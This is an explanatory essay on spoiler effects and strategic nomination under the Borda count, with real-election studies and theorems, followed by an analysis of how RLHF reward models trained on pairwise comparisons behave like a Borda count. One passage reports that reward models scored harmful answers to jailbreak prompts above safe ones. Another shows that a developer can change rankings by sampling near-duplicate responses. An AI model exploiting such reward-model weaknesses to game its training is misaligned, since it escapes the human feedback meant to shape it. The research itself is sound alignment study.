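Spoilers are best known from plurality elections, where they work in almost the opposite way to spoilers under Borda. Under plurality, a newcomer can change the other alternatives' scores only by taking first-place votes from them, as Rubio did to Kasich in Maskin's primary example. It tends to take the most votes from the alternative it most resembles.

In the table below, 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B. In the middle column, C resembles A: 31 voters rank A-C-B, 29 rank C-A-B, 20 rank B-A-C and 20 rank B-C-A. In the last column, every voter ranks C immediately below B.

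| Rule | Without C | C resembles A | C just below B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 60, B 40 | A 31, B 40, C 29 | A 60, B 40, C 0 |
| Borda | A 60, B 40 | A 111, B 80, C 109 | A 120, B 140, C 40 |

When C resembles A, adding C makes A lose the plurality election but increases A's Borda lead over B from 20 points to 31. When C is a weaker version of B, adding C has no effect under plurality but makes B the Borda winner. A party therefore has a reason to unite behind one candidate if it expects a plurality vote, but may have a reason to nominate several if it expects a Borda count.

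A Borda spoiler can also change the winner without being anyone's first choice, whereas a plurality spoiler needs some first-choice votes. This makes a Borda spoiler harder to recognise from the usual signs of popularity.

### How often does it happen with real ballots?

Fox and Bruyns looked for spoilers in the 396 American ranked-choice elections in their collection that had ten or fewer candidates. For each election, they removed every possible set of losing candidates in turn and recounted the ballots. They recorded a spoiler effect if any removal changed the winner. This method finds more cases than removing losers one at a time would.

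Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so the results depend on what those ballots are worth. The table shows the points for a voter who ranks k of n candidates. (These variants give a last place 1 point rather than 0, which makes no difference on complete ballots.)

| Variant | Ranked candidates | Unranked candidates | Elections with a spoiler effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | n, n − 1, n − 2, … | 0 | 3.3% |
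| Averaged | n, n − 1, n − 2, … | equal shares of the unused points | 4.3% |
| Exponential | each place earns twice the one below | equal shares of the unused points | 4.8% |
| Quadratic | steps grow by one point towards the top | equal shares of the unused points | 5.1% |
| Modified | k, k − 1, …, 1 | 0 | 9.6% |

The rates correspond to between 13 and 38 of the 396 elections. In most of these, the Condorcet winner had lost. If only the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner remain, the result usually changes.

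The 2022 race for Alaska House District 6 is an example of the lead-change formula. The Republican Sarah Vance faced two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. Vance had 52% of the first-place votes and beat Flora head to head by 5,001 to 4,393, a lead of 608. Bryant had 351 of the 9,519 first-place votes. The averaged count treats a ballot that ranks neither of two candidates as half a vote for each. Under this count, Flora gets 6,896.5 votes against Bryant, and Vance gets 6,196. Bryant's presence therefore moves the lead 700.5 points towards Flora, who wins the Borda count by 92.5.

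The modified count also elects Flora, while the untreated count elects Vance. This is probably because 3,907 of Vance's 4,960 first-choice supporters ranked nobody else. Each of those ballots puts Vance ahead of Flora by three points under the untreated count, 1.5 under the averaged count and one under the modified count.

The untreated count's low spoiler rate is therefore only weak evidence in its favour. Under this count, voters can help their favourite by ranking no one else, and in 46.6% of the elections some losing candidate could have won if their supporters had ranked fewer names. The count can even overrule a majority when there are only two candidates. In a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358, but the untreated count elects Thomas by 30,286 points to 30,226 because more of Thomas's supporters left the other name off.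 The spoiler rate misses such failures because there is no third candidate to remove.

Some spoiler effects also occur under rules other than the Borda count. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, the three candidates formed a majority cycle, so whoever won would have lost to one of the others head to head. Any rule that follows the majority when two candidates remain must therefore have a spoiler effect in that election.

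The Borda count can also avoid a spoiler that affects another rule. In the Alaska special election that Peltola won under instant-runoff voting, Begich would have won if Palin had not run. All five Borda variants elect Begich, who beats each of the others head to head, and they still elect him if either Palin or Peltola is removed. However, Fox and Bruyns cite a spoiler rate of 1.6% for instant-runoff voting, lower than for any of their Borda variants, though the comparison is rough because that figure comes from a different set of elections.

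Scottish council elections allow a more direct comparison between rules. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024) recounted 999 of these elections, nearly all for three or four seats, removing one losing candidate at a time. Under Borda, they gave the seats to the candidates with the most points, and they handled incomplete ballots in two ways.

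| Rule | Elections with a spoiler, out of 999 |
|---|---|
| Borda, unranked candidates get the points for the next free place | 165 |
| Most first places | 105 |
| Single transferable vote, as used in Scotland | 49 |
| Borda, unranked candidates get nothing | 44 |

Giving unranked candidates the points for the next free place produces the same order as the modified count, because it adds the same number of points to every candidate on the ballot. This treatment is therefore especially prone to spoilers in both the American and Scottish results. Whether the Borda count does better or worse than counting first places also depends on how unranked candidates are treated.

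The Scottish rates look high partly because each election fills several seats, and a change in any one of them counts as a spoiler effect. Of the 3,473 seats, removing a single loser could have changed who won 176 (about 5%) under the more vulnerable version of the Borda count and 44 (about 1%) under the other. In 65 of the 165 affected elections, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes was a spoiler. None of these elections used the Borda count, so the parties had no reason to consider its effects when choosing candidates.

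## How can nominating alternatives decide a Borda election?

Strategic nomination means adding or withdrawing alternatives to change the result among the others. Unlike dishonest voting, it works even if every voter ranks the final list sincerely. Under the Borda count, a faction usually does this by nominating weaker versions of its favourite.

### Clones

In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman gave the subject its modern form, starting with a story from his childhood. At 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) retells the story and gives the definition of clones that Tideman drew from it. Two or more alternatives, but not the whole list, are clones if no voter ranks any other alternative between them or tied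 with one of them. Voters may rank the clones in different orders.

Under this definition, two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, even if they are very different. Two nearly identical candidates are not clones if even one voter ranks someone else between them.

A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set of clones, or whether a particular alternative outside the set wins. The removal may change which clone wins. This condition is much weaker than menu independence, which covers the removal of any alternative.

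Some rules fail the test by penalizing clones. Under plurality, for example, similar candidates split first-place votes. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2010 *New York Times* report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Greens and admitted that they might take votes from Democrats.

Under the Borda count, a candidate benefits when a similar but weaker candidate is nominated. In the five-voter example, B loses to A by 3 votes to 2 but wins once C, a weaker clone of B, is added.

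Cloning one alternative can also help a different one. The Copeland rule scores each alternative by the number of head-to-head contests it wins minus the number it loses. Suppose one voter ranks A-B-C, one ranks B-C-A and two rank C-A-B. C beats A and ties with B, so C wins with a score of 1, ahead of A with 0. If B is replaced with three clones, A beats all three and wins with a score of 2, while C ties with all three and stays at 1.

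The same thing can happen under Borda. If six voters rank A-B-C, three rank B-C-A and one ranks C-A-B, A beats B by 13 points to 12. C is not a clone of A or B, but adding a second C next to the first on every ballot gives A six more points and B nine, so B wins by 21 to 19.

### When does a clone help?

By the lead-change formula, adding a clone of B helps B against A only if more voters prefer B to the clone than prefer A to B. If 60% of voters prefer A to B, more than 60% of all voters must rank the clone below B.

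A minority faction therefore needs to nominate a second alternative that is clearly inferior to its first, such as a less experienced politician with the same platform, or the same proposal at a slightly higher price.

Adding a candidate can also change the winner when the candidates simply differ in their political positions. In an example with 100 voters spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, each voter prefers whichever candidate is nearer. With A at 42 and B at 62, A wins by 52 votes to 48. Then C enters at 72. The ten voters between 57 and 67 rank B first, C second and A third, while no voter ranks A first, C second and B third. B now wins the Borda count with 115 points, against 109 for A and 76 for C. C isn't a clone of B, because the five voters between 52 and 57 rank A between B and C.

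### When both sides add clones

The majority can copy the tactic. Suppose A's side runs a candidates and B's side runs b, counting A and B themselves. Every voter ranks each side's candidates together, with A and B at the top of their groups. A supporter of A then puts A in first place and B in place a + 1, which gives A a lead of a points. A supporter of B gives B a lead of b points. If a share p of the voters prefers A, the lead of A over B per voter is

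pa − (1 − p)b.

So the winning side is the one with the larger product of supporters and candidates. With 60 voters for A and 40 for B, the scores look like this:

| A's side runs | B's side runs | A's score | B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 | A wins |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 140 | B wins |
| 2 | 2 | 220 | 180 | A wins |
| 2 | 3 | 280 | 280 | Tie |
| 2 | 4 | 340 | 380 | B wins |
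| 3 | 4 | 440 | 420 | A wins |

If both sides run the same number of candidates, the majority wins, just as it would with one candidate each. But without a limit on nominations, the losing side can always add enough candidates to retake the lead, so the race to nominate more has no stopping point. With an equal cap on each side, both would nominate as many candidates as allowed, and the majority would win.

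When candidates are hard to field, the majority has an advantage. B's side needs more than three candidates for every two on A's side, and a faction with 10% support would need more than nine for each opposing candidate. The minority's best chance is to nominate late or to face opponents who don't understand the rule.

The calculation also assumes that voters agree on who is best within each group, which becomes less plausible as the groups grow. If everyone instead orders the candidates within each group at random, A's supporters place A an average of (a + b)/2 places above B, and B's supporters place B the same distance above A, so the majority's candidate is ahead on average however many candidates either side runs.

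### Which candidates can cloning elect?

Elkind and colleagues consider a campaign manager who knows the ballots and wants to elect a particular candidate, X. The manager can replace any candidate with a group of clones but does not control how voters order the clones within each group. The manager succeeds if X or one of X's clones finishes first or ties for first.

If voters order the clones in the way that suits the manager, cloning can elect any candidate X under Borda unless some rival ranks above X on every ballot. The manager clones X and hopes that all voters rank the copies in the same order. For each rival ahead of X, the number of extra copies needed to close the gap is the difference in points divided by the number of voters who prefer X to that rival, rounded up. The largest of these numbers is enough to close every gap.

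In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, adding copies of the last-placed candidate, C, can make C win. C starts with 33 points, against 109 for B and 101 for A, and loses head-to-head to B by 69 to 12 and to A by 60 to 21. If every voter ranks the copies just below C, each copy gives C 81 more points and B only 69, which narrows B's 76-point lead by 12. Seven copies are therefore enough, and the scores become 600 for C, 592 for B and 521 for A.

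The manager may want a plan that succeeds however the voters order the clones. The worst case for X is an even split, where each copy gains half a point per voter for every extra copy. The manager should also expect this result if voters order the copies at random. Cloning X then gains ground only on rivals that X beats head to head, and loses ground to those that beat X. On Condorcet's ballots, such a plan cannot work for C, but it can work for A, which beats B by 41 to 40. One extra copy is enough for A if every voter ranks it below the original, while seventeen extra copies guarantee that some version of A finishes ahead of B.

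A candidate's manager sometimes does better by cloning a different candidate. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank A-X-Y-Z and one ranks Z-X-Y-A, so A has 9 points and X has 8. Each extra clone of X gives A three more points and the copies of X an average of two more each. If X's manager instead clones Y, which every voter ranks just below X, each extra clone gives X four more points and A three. Two extra clones of Y put X ahead by 16 to 15, regardless of how voters order the clones.

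The results for other rules put Borda's weakness in proportion:

| Rule | Cloning can elect X if voters order the clones helpfully and | Can success be certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | at least one voter ranks X first | Never |
| Anti-plurality | (no further condition) | Always |
| Borda | no rival is above X on every ballot | In some elections |
| Copeland, odd number of voters | no rival beats both X and everyone X beats | Whenever cloning can succeed at all |

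Under plurality, the manager clones X's rivals to split their votes, but this fails if all the voters agree on which clone is best. Under Borda, such agreement is what makes cloning X itself effective.

If each extra candidate costs the same and the voters order the clones helpfully, the division above gives the cheapest plan almost immediately. If some candidates are cheaper to clone than others, finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. In the hard cases, the manager can clone only minor candidates, each of whom helps X against three particular rivals. To stay within the budget, the manager must choose a set of minor candidates that covers every rival exactly once, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Elkind and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a plan that is certain to succeed.

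This hardness gives a Borda election little protection, because it comes from having to choose among many people's candidates at different prices. A party that nominates only its own members just has to do the division. Suitable clones can be hard to find among politicians, but Elkind and colleagues mention software agents that vote on a joint plan and can easily propose minor variations of it.

### Candidates who run or withdraw by choice

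Candidates may also care who wins if they lose. In the five-voter example, A wins unless C runs. C has no chance of winning, but should still run if C prefers B to A, and withdraw if C prefers A to B.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that the choice of voting rule cannot remove this incentive. They consider at least three potential candidates and a rule that picks one winner, using only the voters' rankings of those who run. The voters are a separate group from the candidates and may have any strict rankings. The theorem uses two conditions:

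- Unanimity: a candidate whom every voter ranks first among those running wins.
- Candidate stability: when everyone is running, no candidate can get a result they prefer by withdrawing alone.

Only a dictatorship meets both. One voter's favourite wins when all the candidates run, and again when any single candidate drops out.

The proof, which appears in full in Dutta and colleagues' 1998 draft, first shows that under a candidate-stable rule, one loser's withdrawal can never change the winner. The count doesn't depend on what the candidates themselves want, so if a loser's withdrawal changed the winner from A to B, that loser might prefer B and would then withdraw. This would violate candidate stability.

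Now suppose every voter puts A and B in the top two places, in either order. If B does not win, B can withdraw without changing the result. Everyone then ranks A first, so A wins by unanimity and must also have won before B withdrew. The winner is therefore always A or B. A similar argument shows that if all voters have the same top three, one of those three wins.

Among the top three candidates, removing a loser doesn't change the winner, so the rule's choices form a ranking. The choice between any two also depends only on how voters order those two. Arrow's theorem then implies that one voter dictates the result among the three. The rest of the proof moves candidates up and down the ballots to show that the same voter dictates the result for every trio, and then for every profile.

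When the candidates are also voters, as in a committee that elects its own chair, some non-dictatorial rules are stable, but the Borda count and most other familiar rules are not. The candidates may also be unable to settle on a list. The 1998 draft describes a vote in several stages, with four voters and four candidates, in which some candidate always wants to join or leave the list, whoever else is on it.

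Like Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't show how often the problem arises. It applies to plurality as much as to Borda, so it isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

### How often does it pay to run or withdraw?

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) uses simulations to estimate how often nominating alternatives can decide an election. It generates elections from positions in a political space, from random preferences, and from American voters' ratings of real politicians. The nomination results come only from the first method, because it also gives the candidates preferences about one another.

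In that model, 99 voters and all the candidates get random positions on four issues, drawn from a normal distribution. Everyone prefers candidates who are closer to them, and all the voters are sincere. For strategic exit, Green-Armytage checked whether any losing candidate could get a result they preferred by withdrawing. For strategic entry, he started with two candidates and some outsiders, and checked whether any one outsider could get a result they preferred by running and losing.

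The table includes two rules that have not come up yet. Coombs repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last-place votes. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad.

| Rule | Exit, 3 running | Exit, 15 running | Entry, 1 outsider | Entry, 15 outsiders | Entry, 35 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 13.9% |
| Coombs | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
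| Minimax | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Instant runoff | 1.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Two-round runoff | 1.5% | 44.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Plurality | 9.1% | 54.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Borda gives outsiders the most reason to run, which would push up the number of candidates. Plurality gives losing candidates the most reason to withdraw, and Green-Armytage suggests that this helps explain why countries with plurality elections tend to have two main parties.

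With only two candidates, every rule in the table elects the majority's choice, so each successful entry overturns that choice. In about one in seven Borda races, at least one of 35 outsiders could do this without winning.

These outsiders took random positions, so a party that designs its extra candidates to be slightly worse than its favourite should do better than the outsiders in the table. Green-Armytage also let groups of candidates enter or leave together and reported no interesting difference, but those candidates too had random positions. On the other hand, the simulation checks only whether a useful entry exists. Real candidates would have to recognise the opportunity from imperfect polls, and their opponents could respond.

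### Kiribati and Nauru

The best-documented political case comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island state where members of parliament choose which of their colleagues may run for president. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) describes the procedure and the 1991 contest, drawing on an earlier analysis by Howard Van Trease. Each member ranks four nominees, who receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The four nominees with the highest totals go on the public ballot, and voters elect one by plurality.

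In 1991 the popular president, Ieremia Tabai, had served the maximum three terms. Four parliamentary groups put forward two nominees each. The government wanted Teatao Teannaki, and an independent group called Waaki ae Boou wanted Roniti Teiwaki. Their main rivals were Teburoro Tito, the popular opposition leader, and Tewareka Tentoa, who led another independent group.

The government and Waaki ae Boou agreed to exchange preferences. Their members supported each other's leading nominee and gave their lower rankings to candidates with little chance of becoming president. Tito and Tentoa received strong first-place support from their own groups but few points from anyone else, and neither reached the public ballot. Teannaki then won the presidency with 46% of the vote to Teiwaki's 42%.

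Reilly's account documents the eight nominations, the exchange of preferences and the exclusion of the two rivals. It is less clear how much the extra nominees contributed. According to the online encyclopedia article *1991 Kiribati presidential election*, each group nominated its preferred choice and an extra candidate to improve its chances. But the usual Borda mechanism, in which an extra nominee adds to other candidates' scores, can't have been at work, because a first place in Kiribati is worth 4 points however many nominees there are.

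A spare nominee can take a place that would otherwise go to a serious rival. Each member has 10 points to give. If a bloc spreads its points evenly over four nominees, each gets 2.5 points per member of the bloc, while an outsider can get at most 4 points from each of the other members. A bloc with more than 8/13 of the members, about 62%, can therefore fill all four places whatever the others do. A smaller bloc can succeed if its opponents are divided, as they were in 1991. The bloc needs four harmless nominees to vote for, and the spare nominees helped to supply them. Their role is an inference from the rules, and the case is better evidence of coordinated voting than of cloning.

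Nauru has used its version of the Borda count, with points of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, for parliamentary elections since 1971. Voters must rank every candidate. Because the steps between ranks shrink, adding clones has less effect than under the ordinary Borda count, but it can still change the winner. Suppose 100 voters are filling one seat and 60 of them prefer A to B. A wins by 80 points to 70. If B's supporters add three candidates whom everyone ranks just below B, A drops to 68 points and B still has 70. A still gets a full point from each of its own supporters, while B gets half a point from each of them, so a majority of two-thirds or more is safe from this tactic. Under the ordinary Borda count, only unanimous support is safe. Nauru's districts elect two or four members rather than one, and Reilly found no formal parties there that might coordinate a list of clones.

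## Why does training a reward model on comparisons resemble a Borda count?

Few electorates use the Borda count, but AI developers use something close to it when they train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores. The annotators are in effect voters, and the responses are the alternatives. Nobody picks a voting rule, but fitting the reward model combines the annotators' choices into one ranking even when they disagree.

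### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and OpenAI split the ranking into all its pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. A response's Borda score on a ranking is the number of these comparisons it wins.

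Turning wins into scores takes a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a score r(y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y to z at

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88% of the time. These win rates depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

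The loss on a single comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss, which also makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

This treats disagreement as random noise around one true set of scores. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and some of the remaining disagreement probably reflected different ideas of a good answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the question the annotator was asked. For example, half of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic records which response was more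 helpful, and the other half records which was more harmless. When a reward model is trained on both halves, the two instructions play the role of voters.

### The equivalence theorem

Take one prompt and a finite list of responses. The developer draws two responses independently for each comparison, and D(z) is the probability of drawing z. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, with P(y, y) = ½. The Borda score of y is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn comparison response:

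Borda(y) = Σ D(z) P(y, z), summed over every response z.

If every response is equally likely to be drawn, this gives the same order as the ordinary Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents the theorem that connects the Borda count to reward models. With unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores.

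The proof needs only the condition for a minimum. Consider one pair, and let d = r(y) − r(z). Its expected loss is −P(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) log σ(−d), which has slope σ(d) − P(y, z). At the best scores, a small change in r(y) cannot reduce the total loss, so the slopes of all the pairs containing y must cancel out once each is weighted by how often the pair occurs. That gives

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y, z) = Borda(y).

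The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y, and the right-hand side is its actual average win rate. Let f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response and always increases with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), whichever of two responses has the higher Borda score also has the higher fitted score.

If one response wins every comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, when all pairs are equally common, each response's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a small multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda order.

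In the five-voter example, three annotators rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A. If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ballots with colours as the alternatives.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Share predicted by the scores |
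|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first also has the majority preferring the wrong option. But A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, as the theorem requires. Without C, the fit would reproduce the 60% exactly and put A 0.41 points ahead.

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Halpern and colleagues also trace the equation between actual and predicted win rates to Zermelo. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal explored similar results in 2014, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the theorem to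 RLHF. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the model had actually generated the results, but hidden context makes that assumption doubtful in RLHF.

Another test used a synthetic problem whose alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. A number below 0.8 is worth its own value. A number from 0.8 up is worth either double its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Ranking by average value puts these gambles at the top. The Borda count ranks them level with safe numbers between 0.35 and 0.45, because a gamble loses to every safe number half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

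An experiment with language models fits the same account but tests it less directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and checked whether reward models scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained on helpfulness choices did so for 52% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness choices did so for 4%, and the model trained on both did so for 25%. Training on both evidently produced a compromise between the two criteria, though other ways of averaging them might have produced a similar figure.

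### The comparison set as a list of candidates

In an election, an alternative is either on the list or not. In a reward model's training data, it can be there to any degree, because the developer may draw it often or rarely. The lead of A over B is

Σ D(z) [P(A, z) − P(B, z)],

which is the lead-change formula with each comparison response weighted by how often it turns up.

Suppose that C makes up a share q of the draws in the five-voter example, and that A and B split the rest equally. Draws of A or B favour A by 0.1, while draws of C favour B by 0.4, so A's lead is 0.1 − 0.5q. B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. The developer can therefore change the winner by sampling C more often, without adding responses or annotators.

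Developers usually use their own language models to write the responses that annotators compare. Most of InstructGPT's came from models that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's method can be repeated, with annotators comparing new responses from the latest model. Each round can change D, which can change the order of two responses even if the annotators' opinions stay the same. A model that keeps rephrasing one answer gives that answer more weight.

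Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a small difference in reward. The standard method maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the five-voter example, B's reward is only 0.3 points higher than A's, but with β = 10 the ratio of B's probability to A's increases about 20-fold.

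### When does the comparison set make no difference?

The formula above implies that A leads B for every choice of D if A does better than B against some comparison responses and at least as well against the rest. If A does better against some and B does better against others, a developer can put either one ahead by drawing more of the comparison responses against which that one does better.

The choice of comparison set doesn't change how responses rank if a single Bradley–Terry model really generates the choices. Each response then has a true score u, and P(y, z) = σ(u(y) − u(z)). A response with a higher u has a better chance against every opponent, so it ranks higher whichever opponents the developer draws.

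The same argument covers some kinds of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward model ranks responses by their average utility if hidden context acts like noise drawn independently for each response from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The chance that one response beats another then depends only on the gap between their averages, so the response with the lower average never has a better chance than the other of beating a third response.

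Hamilton and colleagues describe a simple test of whether one set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit the choices. The odds must multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. Borda's 21 ballots fail this test. C beats B and B beats A, each by 13 to 8, so C should beat A about 73% of the time, but it does so only 62% of the time. When choices fail the test, changing D can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't here. The order is C, B, A for every D, because C does at least as well as B against all three responses, and B does at least as well as A.

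The five-voter example shows the more serious failure. A is polarising because three annotators rank it first and two rank it below even C. No single score for A can express both opinions, so its apparent quality depends on how many comparisons with C the data contain. Mixed populations cause problems even if each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with only two such annotators and two responses, no method can reliably recover the average of their scores, however many comparisons it has.

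Annotators who agree about quality can also make choices that no single set of scores fits. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers differences that are large but hard to notice. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is obvious. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but if the three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank B first.

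Xing also looked for such misfits in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses from two AI models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce a share at least that large less than 1% of the time. But the misfit is small, and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The analysis also combines votes on many prompts into one result per pair of models, so it provides little evidence about disagreement over a single contentious prompt.

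### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem assumes that the developer draws the two responses independently. Real datasets may pair some responses far more often than others, and the fit then no longer follows average win rates. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition that each response's total wins must equal the wins its score predicts against the responses it was compared with. Suppose S beats W 88% of the time. X is compared only with S and wins half the time, while Y is compared only with W and wins three quarters of the time. The fit gives S and X 2 points each, Y 1.1 and W 0. X ranks above Y despite its lower win rate, which sensibly corrects for X's stronger opponent.

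The correction is reliable only if one set of scores fits everyone's choices. Otherwise the result depends on how often each pair is compared, as well as on which alternatives are listed. In Xing's example, B leads when the three pairs are equally common, but A leads if comparisons of A with B make up more than about 42% of the data and the other two pairs split the rest equally.

Simplifying the labels also makes training less like a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the annotators' split with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Every P(y, z) then becomes 1 or 0, so the fit ranks responses by how many rivals they beat head to head, as the Copeland rule does. In the five-voter example, A beats both B and C and stays first. More generally, when the majority preferences contain no cycles, the comparison set cannot change the order, because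 a higher response beats everything that a lower one beats. However, a majority of 51% then counts as much as one of 99%.

Practical reward models depart most from the Borda count by computing scores from features of the text, instead of fitting a separate score for each response, so that they can score responses nobody has compared. This can break unanimity, the requirement that a response everyone prefers to another must score higher. If each response had its own score, the fit would always satisfy unanimity when each annotator has a consistent ranking, because the Borda count does.

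Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the guarantee can fail for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses. A version of their construction needs only four responses, each with two features. Two annotators score each response by its first feature plus twice its second, while a third simply dislikes the first feature.

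| Response | Features | Value to the two | Value to the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three annotators prefer Z to Y. But if every annotator compares every pair, the best weights are about 0.33 and 0.21, which put Z just below Y.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. Y and Z have such similar features that reversing their order adds almost nothing to the loss, so the other five comparisons largely determine the weights. The annotators split two to one on all five, so larger weights would reduce the loss on the majority's choices but increase it on the third annotator's. This disagreement limits the size of the weights, and comparisons between very different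 responses have the most influence on how weight is distributed across the features.

If W and X are removed, only the unanimous comparison remains, and the fit ranks Z above Y. Adding those two responses therefore makes the fit rank Y above Z, even though everyone prefers Z. The Borda count never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials uses more responses as the degree increases, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They also show that the choice of comparisons can prevent the failure in linear models. Under some further assumptions, these models satisfy unanimity if the differences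 between the features of compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction.

These proofs show that failures exist, but not how common they are in the large networks developers use. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers some practical evidence about linear models. Its algorithm produces rankings that violate unanimity and majority preference less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit does, and it works with both real preference data and synthetic data.

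## What do near-duplicate responses do to a learned reward?

Standard reward-model training counts ten paraphrases of one answer as ten separate responses, even though a reader would see them as the same answer. An answer with many paraphrases therefore has more influence on how the other answers rank.

### Why generated answers cluster

A language model writes by sampling from a probability distribution. Halpern and colleagues note that this distribution often concentrates on a few kinds of answer. Repeated sampling then returns the same answer with small changes, such as a synonym or an extra sentence. The number of versions of an answer depends on the model, how the developer filters its output, and what people like.

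Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, with time as a river or as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and used a language model to label each one. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In 2,150 responses that Jiang's team shared with them, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Both teams found that one idea dominates, but they disagree about the number of clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so answers to other prompts probably repeat each other less.

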